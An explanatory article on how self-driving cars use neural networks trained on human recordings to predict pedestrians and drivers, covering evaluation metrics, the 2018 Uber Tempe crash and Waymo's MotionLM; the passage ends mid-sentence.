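# Neural-network prediction of human motion in self-driving cars and its dependence on human data

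## How a self-driving car predicts what people will do

A self-driving car uses software to steer, accelerate and brake without a human driver. On public roads it shares space with other road users, such as pedestrians, cyclists and people driving other cars, whom researchers usually call "agents". Software called a motion predictor estimates where each road user will be over the next few seconds. Most motion predictors are now neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers. Engineers tune these numbers on recordings of real traffic until the network's predictions come close to what people did. The planner, another part of the software, uses the predictions to choose a path for the self-driving car, which researchers call the "ego vehicle".

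### From sensors to steering

For example, a self-driving car is slowing to turn right into a side street. A pedestrian stands at the kerb of that street, facing across it, and an oncoming car is signalling left into the same street.

Perception software first turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects. *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues, 2018) describes the list that Uber's self-driving unit used. The list gave each object's bounding box, position, velocity, acceleration, heading and rate of change of heading, with new estimates as often as every tenth of a second. In this scene the list would contain a motionless pedestrian on the pavement and a car rolling slowly in its own lane. A detailed map adds the lanes and the crosswalk.

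Prediction takes the last few seconds of these lists and returns trajectories, which are paths with times attached. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, a survey of the field, write the task as

$$p(\hat{s}_{t+1,\,t+T_f}) = f(o_{t-T_h,\,t})$$

where $o$ stands for the observations of the last $T_h$ seconds, $\hat{s}$ for the states of the road users over the next $T_f$ seconds, and $f$ for the predictor. The $p$ means that the output is a set of possible futures with probabilities. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, a report from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, use 5 seconds of history to predict the next 11.

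The planner then searches for a trajectory for the car that makes progress and stays clear of the predicted trajectories, and control software converts it into steering, throttle and braking. The process repeats moments later, when new sensor data arrive. Shen, Gupta and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* that a path computed once soon becomes outdated because the free space changes as obstacles move, appear and disappear.

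The car cannot plan from people's current positions alone. The side street is empty now, so a planner that used only those positions would treat it as clear. But suppose the car is 15 metres from the crosswalk and moving at 5 metres per second. It will arrive in three seconds, and by then a pedestrian who steps off the kerb now at an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second will be 4.2 metres into the street.

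Extending everyone's current motion in a straight line does not help much, since it predicts that a pedestrian who is standing still will never move. Cui and colleagues measured how quickly this kind of prediction goes wrong. A Kalman filter, a standard method that carries an object's motion forward under simple physical assumptions, was off by 0.54 metres after one second and 10.58 metres after six. A neural network that also predicted a single path, but used a picture of the map and surrounding traffic as input, was off by 0.34 and 4.14 metres at the same points.

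Waymo still describes its system to the public as separate steps of mapping, perceiving, predicting "the many possible paths" of other road users, and planning, but the steps are now less distinct. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one large model, trained as a whole, both predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own trajectories, and a separate onboard layer checks those trajectories. Some research systems go further and map sensor data straight to driving commands. Wang and colleagues object that such a system makes no explicit predictions, so engineers have little to inspect when they want to know whether it handles unusual cases.

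### Several futures, each with a probability

Suppose that in the recordings half of the pedestrians at kerbs like this one cross at once and half wait. After three seconds, the first group is 4.2 metres into the street and the second is still at the kerb. A network that outputs a single position and is trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting 2.1 metres. This gives an average squared error of 4.41, compared with 8.82 for predicting either 0 or 4.2 metres. Training therefore favours a prediction that the pedestrian will have stopped a third or half of the way across, which hardly anybody does.

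Cui and colleagues show the same failure with a car nearing an intersection. Their single-path network predicted roughly the average of going straight and turning right. A network with two outputs predicted both paths and gave the right turn a slightly higher probability. Three time steps later, when the car had kept going straight, the probability of the turn dropped sharply. Each distinct future is called a mode. Predictors now commonly output a handful of modes per road user, each with a probability.

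The car's planner depends on the probability of each predicted path as much as on the path itself. If a pedestrian has a one-in-two chance of crossing, the car should stop short of the crosswalk. If the chance is one in a thousand, stopping for every such pedestrian would make the car useless and hold up the traffic behind it. *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving* (2024) raises this concern about a person walking along the pavement, where one improbable predicted path leads into the road and the vehicle has to react. In the extreme case, which roboticists call the "freezing robot", the vehicle finds no safe move and stays put.

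When Cui and colleagues trained networks by weighting each mode's error by its probability, the modes collapsed into one another, and networks with two, three or four modes did no better than a network with one. They fixed this by finding the mode closest to what happened in each training example, correcting only that mode's positions, and raising its probability while lowering the others'. Many later predictors use a version of this "winner-takes-all" rule.

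Under this rule, nothing corrects the losing modes. Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *From Marginal to Joint Predictions*, looked at all six futures that one such network predicted for a scene in which one car had to yield to another. In one, both cars suddenly drove backwards, and none included the left turn that the yielding driver actually made.

### Separate and joint prediction

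So far each road user has had a private set of futures. Predicting them this way is separate (in the papers, "marginal") prediction, and it amounts to multiplying independent distributions. Joint prediction estimates one distribution over everybody's futures at once. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), another survey, writes the two as

$$p(s_1)\,p(s_2)\cdots p(s_n) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_n)$$

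where $s_i$ is the future of road user $i$.

The side street illustrates the difference. Suppose the pedestrian crosses with probability 0.5 and the oncoming driver turns at once with probability 0.5. The driver is very unlikely to turn if the pedestrian crosses, but will probably turn if the pedestrian waits. The joint probabilities below are invented, but they agree with both separate probabilities.

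| What happens | Separate prediction | Joint prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses, driver turns | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Pedestrian crosses, driver holds back | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Pedestrian waits, driver turns | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Pedestrian waits, driver holds back | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The street is free for the ego vehicle only in the last row. That outcome has a probability of one in four under separate prediction and one in fifty under joint prediction, although both methods give the same probabilities for each person considered alone. Distelzweig et al. (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, describe the fault in separate prediction as averaging over what everybody else might do, and think it limits the use of separate predictions in planning.

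Training a network jointly does not by itself fix this. Konstantinidis and colleagues tested several methods on Argoverse 2, a public collection of 250,000 recorded traffic scenes. They started with a network that predicts each road user separately, multiplied the probabilities of the possible paths, and kept the six most likely combinations. The best of the six missed the road users' final positions by 2.46 metres on average. Retraining the same network on a joint objective increased the error slightly, to 2.52 metres, and barely changed how often predicted road users collided. A redesigned output stage reduced the error to 2.20 metres, with fewer collisions. A model that samples whole scenes reduced it to 2.01 metres, but its predicted road users collided more often than those of the original network.

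### Learning from recordings

Imitation learning means training a model to reproduce what humans did in recorded situations. A planner learns to reproduce the path the human driver took, while a predictor learns to reproduce the path each road user took next. Nobody has to label these paths by hand because the next few seconds of the recording show them.

Each recording shows only one outcome, such as a pedestrian crossing or waiting. To learn that people in a given situation cross about half the time, a network needs many recordings of similar situations. This is a basic reason why predictors need so much human data.

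Driving data is also unbalanced. Baniodeh and colleagues note that uneventful behaviour, such as driving straight, dominates it. The long tail consists of the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common, such as a child running after a ball or a cyclist riding against the traffic. A large fleet will keep meeting such situations, but any particular kind may appear only a few times in the training data, or never.

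Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used. It can occur when a car drives in a new city with different road layouts and driving habits, or when the rules change. Wang and colleagues warn that accuracy often drops significantly in such settings, and that any dataset, however large, contains only a narrow sample of what people do.

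Waymo says that it once relied heavily on data from manual driving and that its fully autonomous mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. This reduces the share of human driving in the recordings of the cars' own motion. But the cars still record the people walking, cycling and driving around them, so the data for predicting what those people will do still comes from humans.

### Scoring a prediction

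The usual way to grade a predictor is an open-loop test: engineers compare its output with a recording, and the output has no effect on what happens next. The commonest score is minADE, the minimum average displacement error. For each predicted path it takes the distance to the recorded position at every time step, averages those distances, and keeps the result for the best path only. A second score, wADE, averages over all the paths, weighted by their probabilities. In a notation close to that of Baniodeh and colleagues,

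$$\text{minADE} = \min_{k}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_t^{\,k} - y_t\rVert \qquad\qquad \text{wADE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_t^{\,k} - y_t\rVert$$

where $\hat{y}_t^{\,k}$ is the position on predicted path $k$ at time $t$, $y_t$ the recorded position, $p_k$ the probability of path $k$, $K$ the number of paths and $T$ the number of time steps.

For example, a predictor might output two paths, each with three time steps. The first path has errors of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres, an average of 1.0, and the second has errors of 2, 4 and 6 metres, an average of 4.0. The predictor gives the first path a probability of 0.1 and the second 0.9. Then minADE is the lower average, 1.0 metre, and wADE is the probability-weighted average, 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 3.7 metres. Swapping the two probabilities would lower wADE to 1.3 metres but leave minADE unchanged.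 The common measure, minADE, therefore doesn't show that the probabilities are badly wrong, and a planner that relied on the 0.9 would prepare for the wrong path.

Miss rate is the share of road users for whom no predicted path comes within a set distance of the recorded position at a given time. *Recover to Predict* (2026) uses a distance of 2 metres at the final time step. Miss rate also does not account for the probabilities assigned to the paths. The paper also reports a score that adds a penalty when the best path had a low probability.

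wADE is also inadequate on its own, because it can favour overconfident predictions. Suppose pedestrians at some kerb wait 60 per cent of the time, and the crossing and waiting paths lie 4 metres apart on average. A predictor that assigns the correct probabilities, 60 per cent to waiting and 40 per cent to crossing, gets an expected wADE of 1.92 metres. One that assigns 100 per cent to waiting gets a better score of 1.60 metres.

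A planner needs calibrated predictions, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. When a calibrated predictor gives a crossing a probability of 10 per cent, the crossing happens about one time in ten. Checking calibration requires comparing a large number of predictions with their outcomes, because a single scene cannot show whether the probabilities are right.

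The choice of score also affects how predictors are trained. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (2026) argues that earlier methods have fitted their training, openly or not, to a particular family of scores. A team competing on minADE, for example, has little reason to get the probabilities right.

Open-loop tests score predictions against recorded traffic, in which people cannot react to what the car does. If the car edges forward, the pedestrian may step back, and the oncoming driver may take the hesitation of both as an invitation to go. A closed-loop test lets the model drive, in simulation or on the road, so that its choices change the situations it meets later. Wang and colleagues caution that a better predictor does not necessarily make a better driving system, particularly when developers train and test it in isolation with perfect perception data.

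Low prediction error on recorded traffic therefore does not ensure that the car will drive safely through the side street. It is still unclear what large datasets of human movement contribute to safe planning and what they leave out.

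## The 2018 Tempe crash and prediction by hand-written assumptions

In 2018 most self-driving systems in use still predicted motion with hand-designed methods. *Uncertainty-aware Short-term Motion Prediction of Traffic Actors for Autonomous Driving* (Djuric, Radosavljevic and colleagues, 2018) describes two examples. Honda's system used a Kalman filter to project each vehicle's current motion forward. Mercedes-Benz's system matched each vehicle to the lanes on a map and generated the paths those lanes allowed. Such methods depend on people doing roughly what the designers assumed. In March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car killed a pedestrian whose behavior its designers had not accounted for.

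Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue on the night of 18 March when a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events from the car's records. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the road was dry, the street lights were on, and the car was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 45 miles per hour (20 metres per second). Herzberg was walking towards that lane from the median on the car's left. The nearest crosswalk was 116 metres away. The car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away.

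### Goals by class

Uber's software assigned every object it detected to a class: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It then generated possible trajectories from the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history, and from a goal that the designers considered typical of its class.

The software generally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane with the traffic. It assigned no goal to an object classified as "other", which it treated as stationary and did not count as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk also had no explicit goal, but the software could still predict a crossing from the person's measured speed if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

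The NTSB does not specify what kind of model turned goals and histories into trajectories. *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), a study of responsibility for AI systems, attributes the predicted trajectories to machine-learning components, but it draws mainly on published reports, including the NTSB's. Whatever the model, the link between an object's class and its goal was an assumption about how road users behave.

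### From detection to impact

The car's records show how the class, the tracking history and the predicted path changed as the car approached.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Tracking history | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None: first detection | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | None: counted as a new object | Stationary |
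| 4.2 | Vehicle | None: class changed | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Kept since 4.2 | Along the left through lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Lost at each switch | Stationary after each switch; along the left lane when the class held |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None: class changed | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Kept since 2.6 | Along the left through lane, beside the car |
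| 1.5 | Other | None: class changed | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | None: class changed | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the system always predicted that Herzberg would stay out of the car's path. The car was slowing slightly by then, but only because its route included a right turn at the next intersection.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, she was partly in the car's lane. Because the software now classed her as an unknown object, it predicted that she would stay there and planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking.

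Three tenths of a second later, that manoeuvre was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It still had not predicted that she would cross. It classed her as a bicycle and reacted because she was already in the car's lane.

### Two faults in the design

One fault was that the software erased an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object. Software needs at least two positions of an object to work out its speed and direction. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it had only one position to work from, and every time but the last it predicted that she would not move.

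Extending the path through Herzberg's lost positions in a straight line would have predicted the collision, although this crude method fails for a pedestrian standing at a kerb. Based on the lane widths in the NTSB's report, she covered roughly 9 metres between detection and impact, or about 1.6 metres per second. She had just entered the left through lane 3.9 seconds before impact, and the car's lane began 4.1 metres further on. At her pace she would reach it in about 2.6 seconds, a little over a second before the car arrived. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 1.9 seconds of her entering the left through lane would have stopped the car before it reached her.

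The design also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, which mattered even when the software kept some history. Between 4.2 and 3.9 seconds before impact, it classed Herzberg as a vehicle, and at her walking pace she moved about half a metre sideways, but it predicted that she would travel up the left lane. A longer history might have corrected this, but it would have had to outweigh the assumption that vehicles follow their lane.

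Accounts differ on whether the software could recognise a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, which appeared shortly before the Board's final report, said that the software could classify someone as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. The final report is inconsistent. One passage attributes the failure to classify Herzberg correctly to the missing crosswalk, but another says that the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of jaywalking. It probably could identify them, because the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, describes how the software might predict the path of someone it continually classified as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It is less clear why the software never classified Herzberg that way. The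 Board notes only that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system.

Uber changed both rules after the crash. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere along a road. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of the software from September 2018. This version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time to prevent the crash. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself. The new software also included other changes and classified Herzberg correctly from early on, so the test can't isolate the effect of either rule change.

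### Why nothing caught the error

When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg, judging by its recorded speeds. Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared. Even if the car had begun braking at that rate immediately, it would have needed about 27 metres to stop from 43 miles per hour.

The software did not brake at that point anyway. Uber had designed it to suppress braking for one second in an emergency, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software would check the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator would take over. The software did not alert the operator when the second began. If hard braking could no longer prevent the collision after that second, the software was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, rather than brake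 hard to reduce the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking might have helped, but Uber had disabled them during automated driving, partly because its radars and Volvo's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming the sensors worked ideally. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

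The operator, who was the last safeguard, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. Uber had used two operators per car until the autumn of 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person. It rarely checked the cabin videos that would have shown phone use.

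The Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed contributing factors that included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency, all of which it attributed to a weak safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, according to Ryan et al.

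That statement of cause does not mention the wrong predictions. They appear in a separate finding, that Uber did not adequately manage the risk from its software's limitations, including the software's inability to classify Herzberg correctly and predict her path. This division seems fair, because test software will make mistakes and Uber had removed or weakened most of what could have made this one harmless. But the suppressed braking and the distracted operator do not explain why the software took 4.4 seconds to recognise a person walking into the car's path as a danger. The two design faults better explain that delay.

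### Learning from what people do

Uber had good reason to expect pedestrians like Herzberg. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves, and Uber trained operators for such encounters on a closed course with motorised dummies. Yet the software had no goal for a pedestrian crossing in the middle of a block. With hand-written goals, experience on the road improves prediction only after an engineer notices a missing goal and adds it.

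A model trained on recordings can pick up such behaviour without anyone listing it first. Djuric and colleagues, who worked in the same Uber unit, made this argument in a paper first posted five months after the crash. They objected that hand-designed models often make assumptions that the data do not support, such as that traffic always follows lanes. They instead trained a neural network on 7.8 million examples from 240 hours of manual driving in Pittsburgh and Phoenix. According to the paper, the network learned that vehicles usually keep to their lanes but could still handle those that did not.

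That network predicted only vehicles. In *Predicting Motion of Vulnerable Road Users using High-Definition Maps and Efficient ConvNets* (2019), Chou, Lin and colleagues at Uber extended the approach to pedestrians and cyclists. They argue that methods relying on hand-designed features are hard to scale to complex traffic.

The Tempe crash only partly supports this argument. It shows that hand-written rules can leave out behaviour that is common and well known to the people running the cars. It does not show that such rules cannot handle jaywalkers, because Uber was able to add the missing goal by hand once it knew that the software needed one. But designers can overlook many other behaviours, and one who has added jaywalking may still have forgotten cyclists who ride against the traffic.

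A trained network also would not have restored the lost tracking history. The networks in both Uber papers rely on other software to track each object. A network that received Herzberg as a new object every few tenths of a second would have had as little past motion to work with as the hand-written rules did.

Learned predictors have also contributed to crashes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that in San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi accelerated towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk because a machine-learned model predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way before the car arrived.

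A network can also lack examples of the behaviour it needs to predict. At the NTSB's request, the city of Tempe counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists along about 150 metres of N. Mill Avenue on one day in June 2018. The road carried about 16,800 northbound vehicles a day. The NTSB suspected that the count was higher than usual because a nearby business had put on a musical event that day. Only some of those people would have crossed the road, fewer at night, and hardly any while pushing a bicycle. A network trained on recordings with few or no such crossings could learn the same assumption that Uber's designers had written down, that anything in a traffic lane will travel along it.

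## MotionLM and the recordings of human motion it learns from

A trained predictor takes its assumptions about people from recordings. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera and colleagues, 2023) describes an influential predictor from Waymo. It builds a possible future by repeatedly choosing each road user's next small movement, given everybody's movements so far, much as a language model writes a sentence by repeatedly choosing the next word, given the words so far.

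### Encoding the scene

MotionLM takes in a map of the road, the states of the traffic lights and the recent motion of the road users. An encoder network converts these inputs into lists of numbers that summarise the scene from the position of each road user whose motion MotionLM will predict.

MotionLM's encoder comes from *Wayformer* (Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2022), an earlier Waymo predictor. Many designs at the time used a separate network for each type of input, so engineers had to decide how large to make each network and where to join them. *Wayformer* instead fed all the inputs into a single transformer, the type of network behind language models. Its attention layers let each item in the scene, such as a stretch of kerb or a cyclist's position a moment ago, draw on information from every other item. The paper reported state-of-the-art results with this simpler design on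 two public benchmarks.

Wayformer predicts one road user at a time. It outputs several paths, each with a probability and a margin of uncertainty, and is trained with a version of the winner-takes-all rule. MotionLM keeps Wayformer's encoder but replaces this output stage.

*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) used a simpler network to measure how much each input helps. Given only one second of each vehicle's own motion, the network predicted six paths, the best of which was off by an average of 2.63 metres over eight seconds. Adding the map cut this error to 1.54 metres. Adding the traffic lights barely changed it (1.52 metres), but adding the motion of nearby road users reduced it to 1.34 metres.

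### Movements as tokens

MotionLM predicts eight seconds ahead in 16 steps of half a second. At each step it selects a motion token for each road user from a fixed set of 169 small movements.

To build this set of tokens, Seff and colleagues started with how far a road user moves forwards and sideways in half a second. They divided the range from −18 to +18 metres in each direction into 128 bins, each about 0.28 metres wide. Because speeds change little in half a second, each token encodes how the movement differs from the previous one. Thirteen possible changes in each direction are enough, which gives 13 × 13 = 169 tokens, whereas encoding every combination of bins would have taken 16,384. The token for no change in either direction repeats the previous movement.

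For example, the pedestrian at the kerb of the side street has been standing still, so "the same again" means that she stays put. The network gives every token a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The values below are invented.

| Token (change across the street, change along it) | Movement in the next half second | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Stays at the kerb | 0.55 |
| (+1, 0) | Moves 0.28 m into the street | 0.16 |
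| (+2, 0) | Moves 0.56 m into the street | 0.25 |
| The other 166 tokens | Anything else | 0.04 in total |

Suppose the recording shows she stepped off the kerb, and (+2, 0) is the token closest to her movement. The loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to this token, or −ln 0.25 = 1.39. If the network had assigned it 0.80, the loss would have been 0.22. If it had spread its probability equally over all 169 tokens, the loss would have been 5.13. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded token more probable, which makes the others less probable.

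At the next step her previous movement is two bins, so (0, 0) now means she keeps walking at about 1.1 metres per second, and (−2, 0) means she stops.

If 30 per cent of pedestrians step off the kerb in situations the network cannot distinguish, the average loss is lowest when the network assigns stepping off a probability of 0.30. MotionLM therefore represents staying and stepping off as separate possibilities, instead of averaging them as a network that predicts a single position would.

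### Moving everybody forward together

MotionLM moves all the road users it is predicting forward one step at a time. The probability of a complete joint future is

$$p_\theta(A_1, \ldots, A_T \mid S) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\prod_{n=1}^{N} p_\theta(a_t^n \mid A_{<t}, S)$$

where $S$ is the encoded scene, $a_t^n$ is the token of road user $n$ at step $t$, $A_t$ is the set of everybody's tokens at that step, $A_{<t}$ is all the tokens from earlier steps, and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers.

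Within a step, the network chooses each road user's token independently. For example, if the oncoming driver has a 0.7 probability of rolling on during the first half second and the pedestrian has a 0.25 probability of moving 0.56 metres into the street, the probability of both is 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175. If she does move, the network takes this into account at the second step, and the probability that he brakes might rise from 0.2 to 0.8. Seff and colleagues justify the half-second delay by noting that drivers generally need at least that long to lift off the accelerator when a vehicle ahead brakes.

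Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which averages the penalty from the worked example over all steps and road users:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p_\theta(\hat a_t^n \mid \hat A_{<t}, S)$$

The hats mark tokens taken from the recording. For two road users over eight seconds, the sum has 32 terms.

During training, the network always receives the recorded tokens for the earlier steps, even where it would have produced different ones. In use, it builds on its own output, so an early error can lead to situations that did not occur in training. Seff and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but say that it did not prevent strong results.

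MotionLM was also tested in a version where the predicted road users could not react to one another. They collided at a rate of about 4.0 per hundred scenes, compared with 2.9 for the full model.

### From samples to a few modes

MotionLM draws tokens at random according to their probabilities until it has a complete future for the scene, then repeats the process to generate more futures. For their benchmark results, Seff and colleagues drew 512 futures from each of eight separately trained copies of the network and grouped similar futures into six joint modes, each with a probability.

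One copy of MotionLM took 20 milliseconds to draw 16 possible futures for two road users and 138 milliseconds to draw 256. The benchmark set-up therefore probably needs more computation than anything a car would run several times a second.

Before each draw, MotionLM keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95 per cent and discards the rest. In the pedestrian example, it would discard all 166 tokens in the last row. Seff and colleagues found that this improved sample quality, but it also removes some rare movements, which may be the ones that matter most for cautious planning.

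In 2023 MotionLM ranked first on Waymo's public benchmark for pairs of interacting road users. The main score, mean average precision, is higher when a model gives high probabilities to paths close to those actually taken, and it weights rare manoeuvres such as U-turns as heavily as common ones. MotionLM scored 0.218, compared with 0.205 for the previous leader. In 41 per cent of the scenes, none of its six joint predictions came close enough to what both road users did. Waymo had chosen these scenes because they were interactive, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary traffic.

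### Where the human data enter

As with other predictors trained by imitation, MotionLM's labels come from what each road user did next in the recording. Software converts the recorded positions into tokens that serve as the correct answers, so nobody has to note that a pedestrian intended to cross.

However, the network can learn only from recorded motion. The 169 tokens can represent the path of a child running out between parked cars, but the probability the network assigns to that path depends on what people did in similar recorded scenes. If almost nobody ran out, training pushes the probability towards zero.

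Seff and colleagues trained and tested MotionLM on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Ettinger and colleagues introduced. The dataset contains 574 hours of traffic from six US cities, divided into more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds. Each scene gives the position, size, heading and velocity of every tracked road user ten times a second, along with a map and the states of the traffic lights. For training, Waymo cuts the scenes into overlapping windows with one second of history and eight seconds of future. Pedestrians appear in 57 per cent of scenes and cyclists in 16 per cent.

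Labelling that much data by hand would have cost too much, so Waymo used automatic labelling. One program finds objects in each lidar frame, another links them over time, and a third refines each object's position using the whole recording. Unlike the software in a moving car, this software doesn't have to run in real time and can use later frames to correct earlier ones. On five test recordings, its position errors were similar to those of human labellers. It still depended on human work, because it learned from another Waymo dataset that includes human labels.

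Ordinary recordings contain mostly uneventful driving, so Waymo (2021) selected scenes in which road users interact. Engineers wrote database queries for events such as merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and close encounters between vehicles and pedestrians, and ran them on a collection that Ettinger and colleagues describe as "orders of magnitude larger" than the published dataset.

The queries used to select scenes reintroduce engineers' ideas about what matters, although each selected scene also contains behaviour that nobody searched for. The selection also changes how often each behaviour appears in the data. If drivers yield in 60 per cent of the selected encounters, they may yield more or less often in ordinary traffic, so a model with well-calibrated probabilities on this dataset may be poorly calibrated on the road.

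Waymo describes the dataset as an unlabelled mixture of manual and autonomous driving. The recording car's path may therefore come from Waymo's software, and some of the people around it were reacting to a car that was driving itself.

### Public and private recordings

The table compares the dataset with three other public ones. The details come from *nuScenes* (2019), *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) for Argoverse 2, and *CROWD* (2026) for NVIDIA's collection.

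| Dataset | Scenes | Total time | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 1,000 of 20 s | 5.5 hours | Boston and Singapore |
| Waymo Open Motion | 103,354 of 20 s | 574 hours | Six US cities |
| Argoverse 2 (motion) | 250,000 of 11 s | About 764 hours | Six US cities |
| NVIDIA PhysicalAI-AV | 306,152 of 20 s | About 1,700 hours | More than 2,500 cities in 25 countries |

The total hours of driving in a dataset are a poor guide to its variety. According to Ettinger and colleagues, a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft had 1,118 hours of driving, nearly twice as much as Waymo's, but covered only 10 kilometres of road, compared with 1,750 kilometres for Waymo's.

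Public collections are still growing. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) uses camera footage from 28 countries that the company NATIX is releasing in stages. NATIX has published 100 hours so far and plans to publish at least 2,000.

Companies hold far more driving data than they release. Baniodeh and colleagues trained Waymo's later models on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, nearly 800 times the length of the public motion dataset. NVIDIA's *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes a proprietary set of about 3.1 million 20-second clips, or roughly 17,000 hours, ten times as much as NVIDIA's public collection.

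Outside researchers can train a model like MotionLM on public data and compare it with others on Waymo's benchmark. Waymo withholds its recordings of what happens next in the test scenes, so competitors cannot train on them. But the benchmark tests research models, and Waymo says that the public data are only a fraction of what its driving software learns from and that nobody should use them to evaluate the real-life performance of any vehicle.

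Outsiders without access to the private recordings cannot count how many show a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the street in the middle of a block. After a crash caused by a wrong prediction, they cannot tell whether such examples were missing or the network failed to learn from them. They also cannot check the probabilities that the deployed predictor gave.

*PAVE* (2025) presents recordings of more than 140 hours of driving by production cars from makers including Tesla, NIO and XPeng, with over 100 of those hours under automated control. Such recordings can show unsafe driving, but not what the software expected other people to do.

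### Predicting how people respond to the car

A planner often needs a prediction of how someone will react to a particular move. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) frames this as the question "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" MotionLM can make such conditional predictions without retraining. Engineers fix the tokens of one road user, such as a turning car, and the model predicts everyone else's.

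In one scene that Seff and colleagues show, MotionLM assigned the highest probability to a pedestrian crossing the road. When they fixed the path of a turning vehicle, the model predicted that the pedestrian would yield. A planner could use this prediction to justify making the turn.

That reading can go wrong in two ways. The first occurs when the model is given, all at once, the whole future path of the road user whose motion is fixed. Suppose the self-driving car is waiting behind another car. In recordings, the rear car usually moves forward when the front car does. A model that learns this pattern may predict that the front car will pull away whenever the self-driving car plans to advance. The plan then looks safe, even though the self-driving car would hit the car in front.

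MotionLM prevents this by letting each movement depend only on earlier ones. When Seff and colleagues removed the restriction, the model's score for predicting individual road users rose from 0.410 to 0.427. They attribute the gain largely to predictions that make no sense as reactions. An open-loop test can therefore give a higher score to a model that would mislead a planner.

The second problem remains even when every movement depends only on the past. People who yielded in the recordings may have yielded for reasons other than the car's move. Consider 1,000 invented encounters in which a driver wants to turn across a pedestrian's path:

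- In 500, the pedestrian waves the driver on. The driver goes in 450 of these, and the pedestrian waits every time.
- In the other 500, the pedestrian gives no signal. The driver goes in only 50, and the pedestrian waits in 25.

The driver went in 500 encounters, and the pedestrian waited in 475 of them, or 95 per cent. A model with no information about the wave will learn that pedestrians almost always wait when the car goes. But if a self-driving car goes every time and pedestrians respond as before, all 500 who wave will wait, but only 250 of the other 500 will. Pedestrians will therefore wait in 75 per cent of encounters, and the chance that one walks into the car's path is 25 per cent rather than 5.

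In the notation of causal inference,

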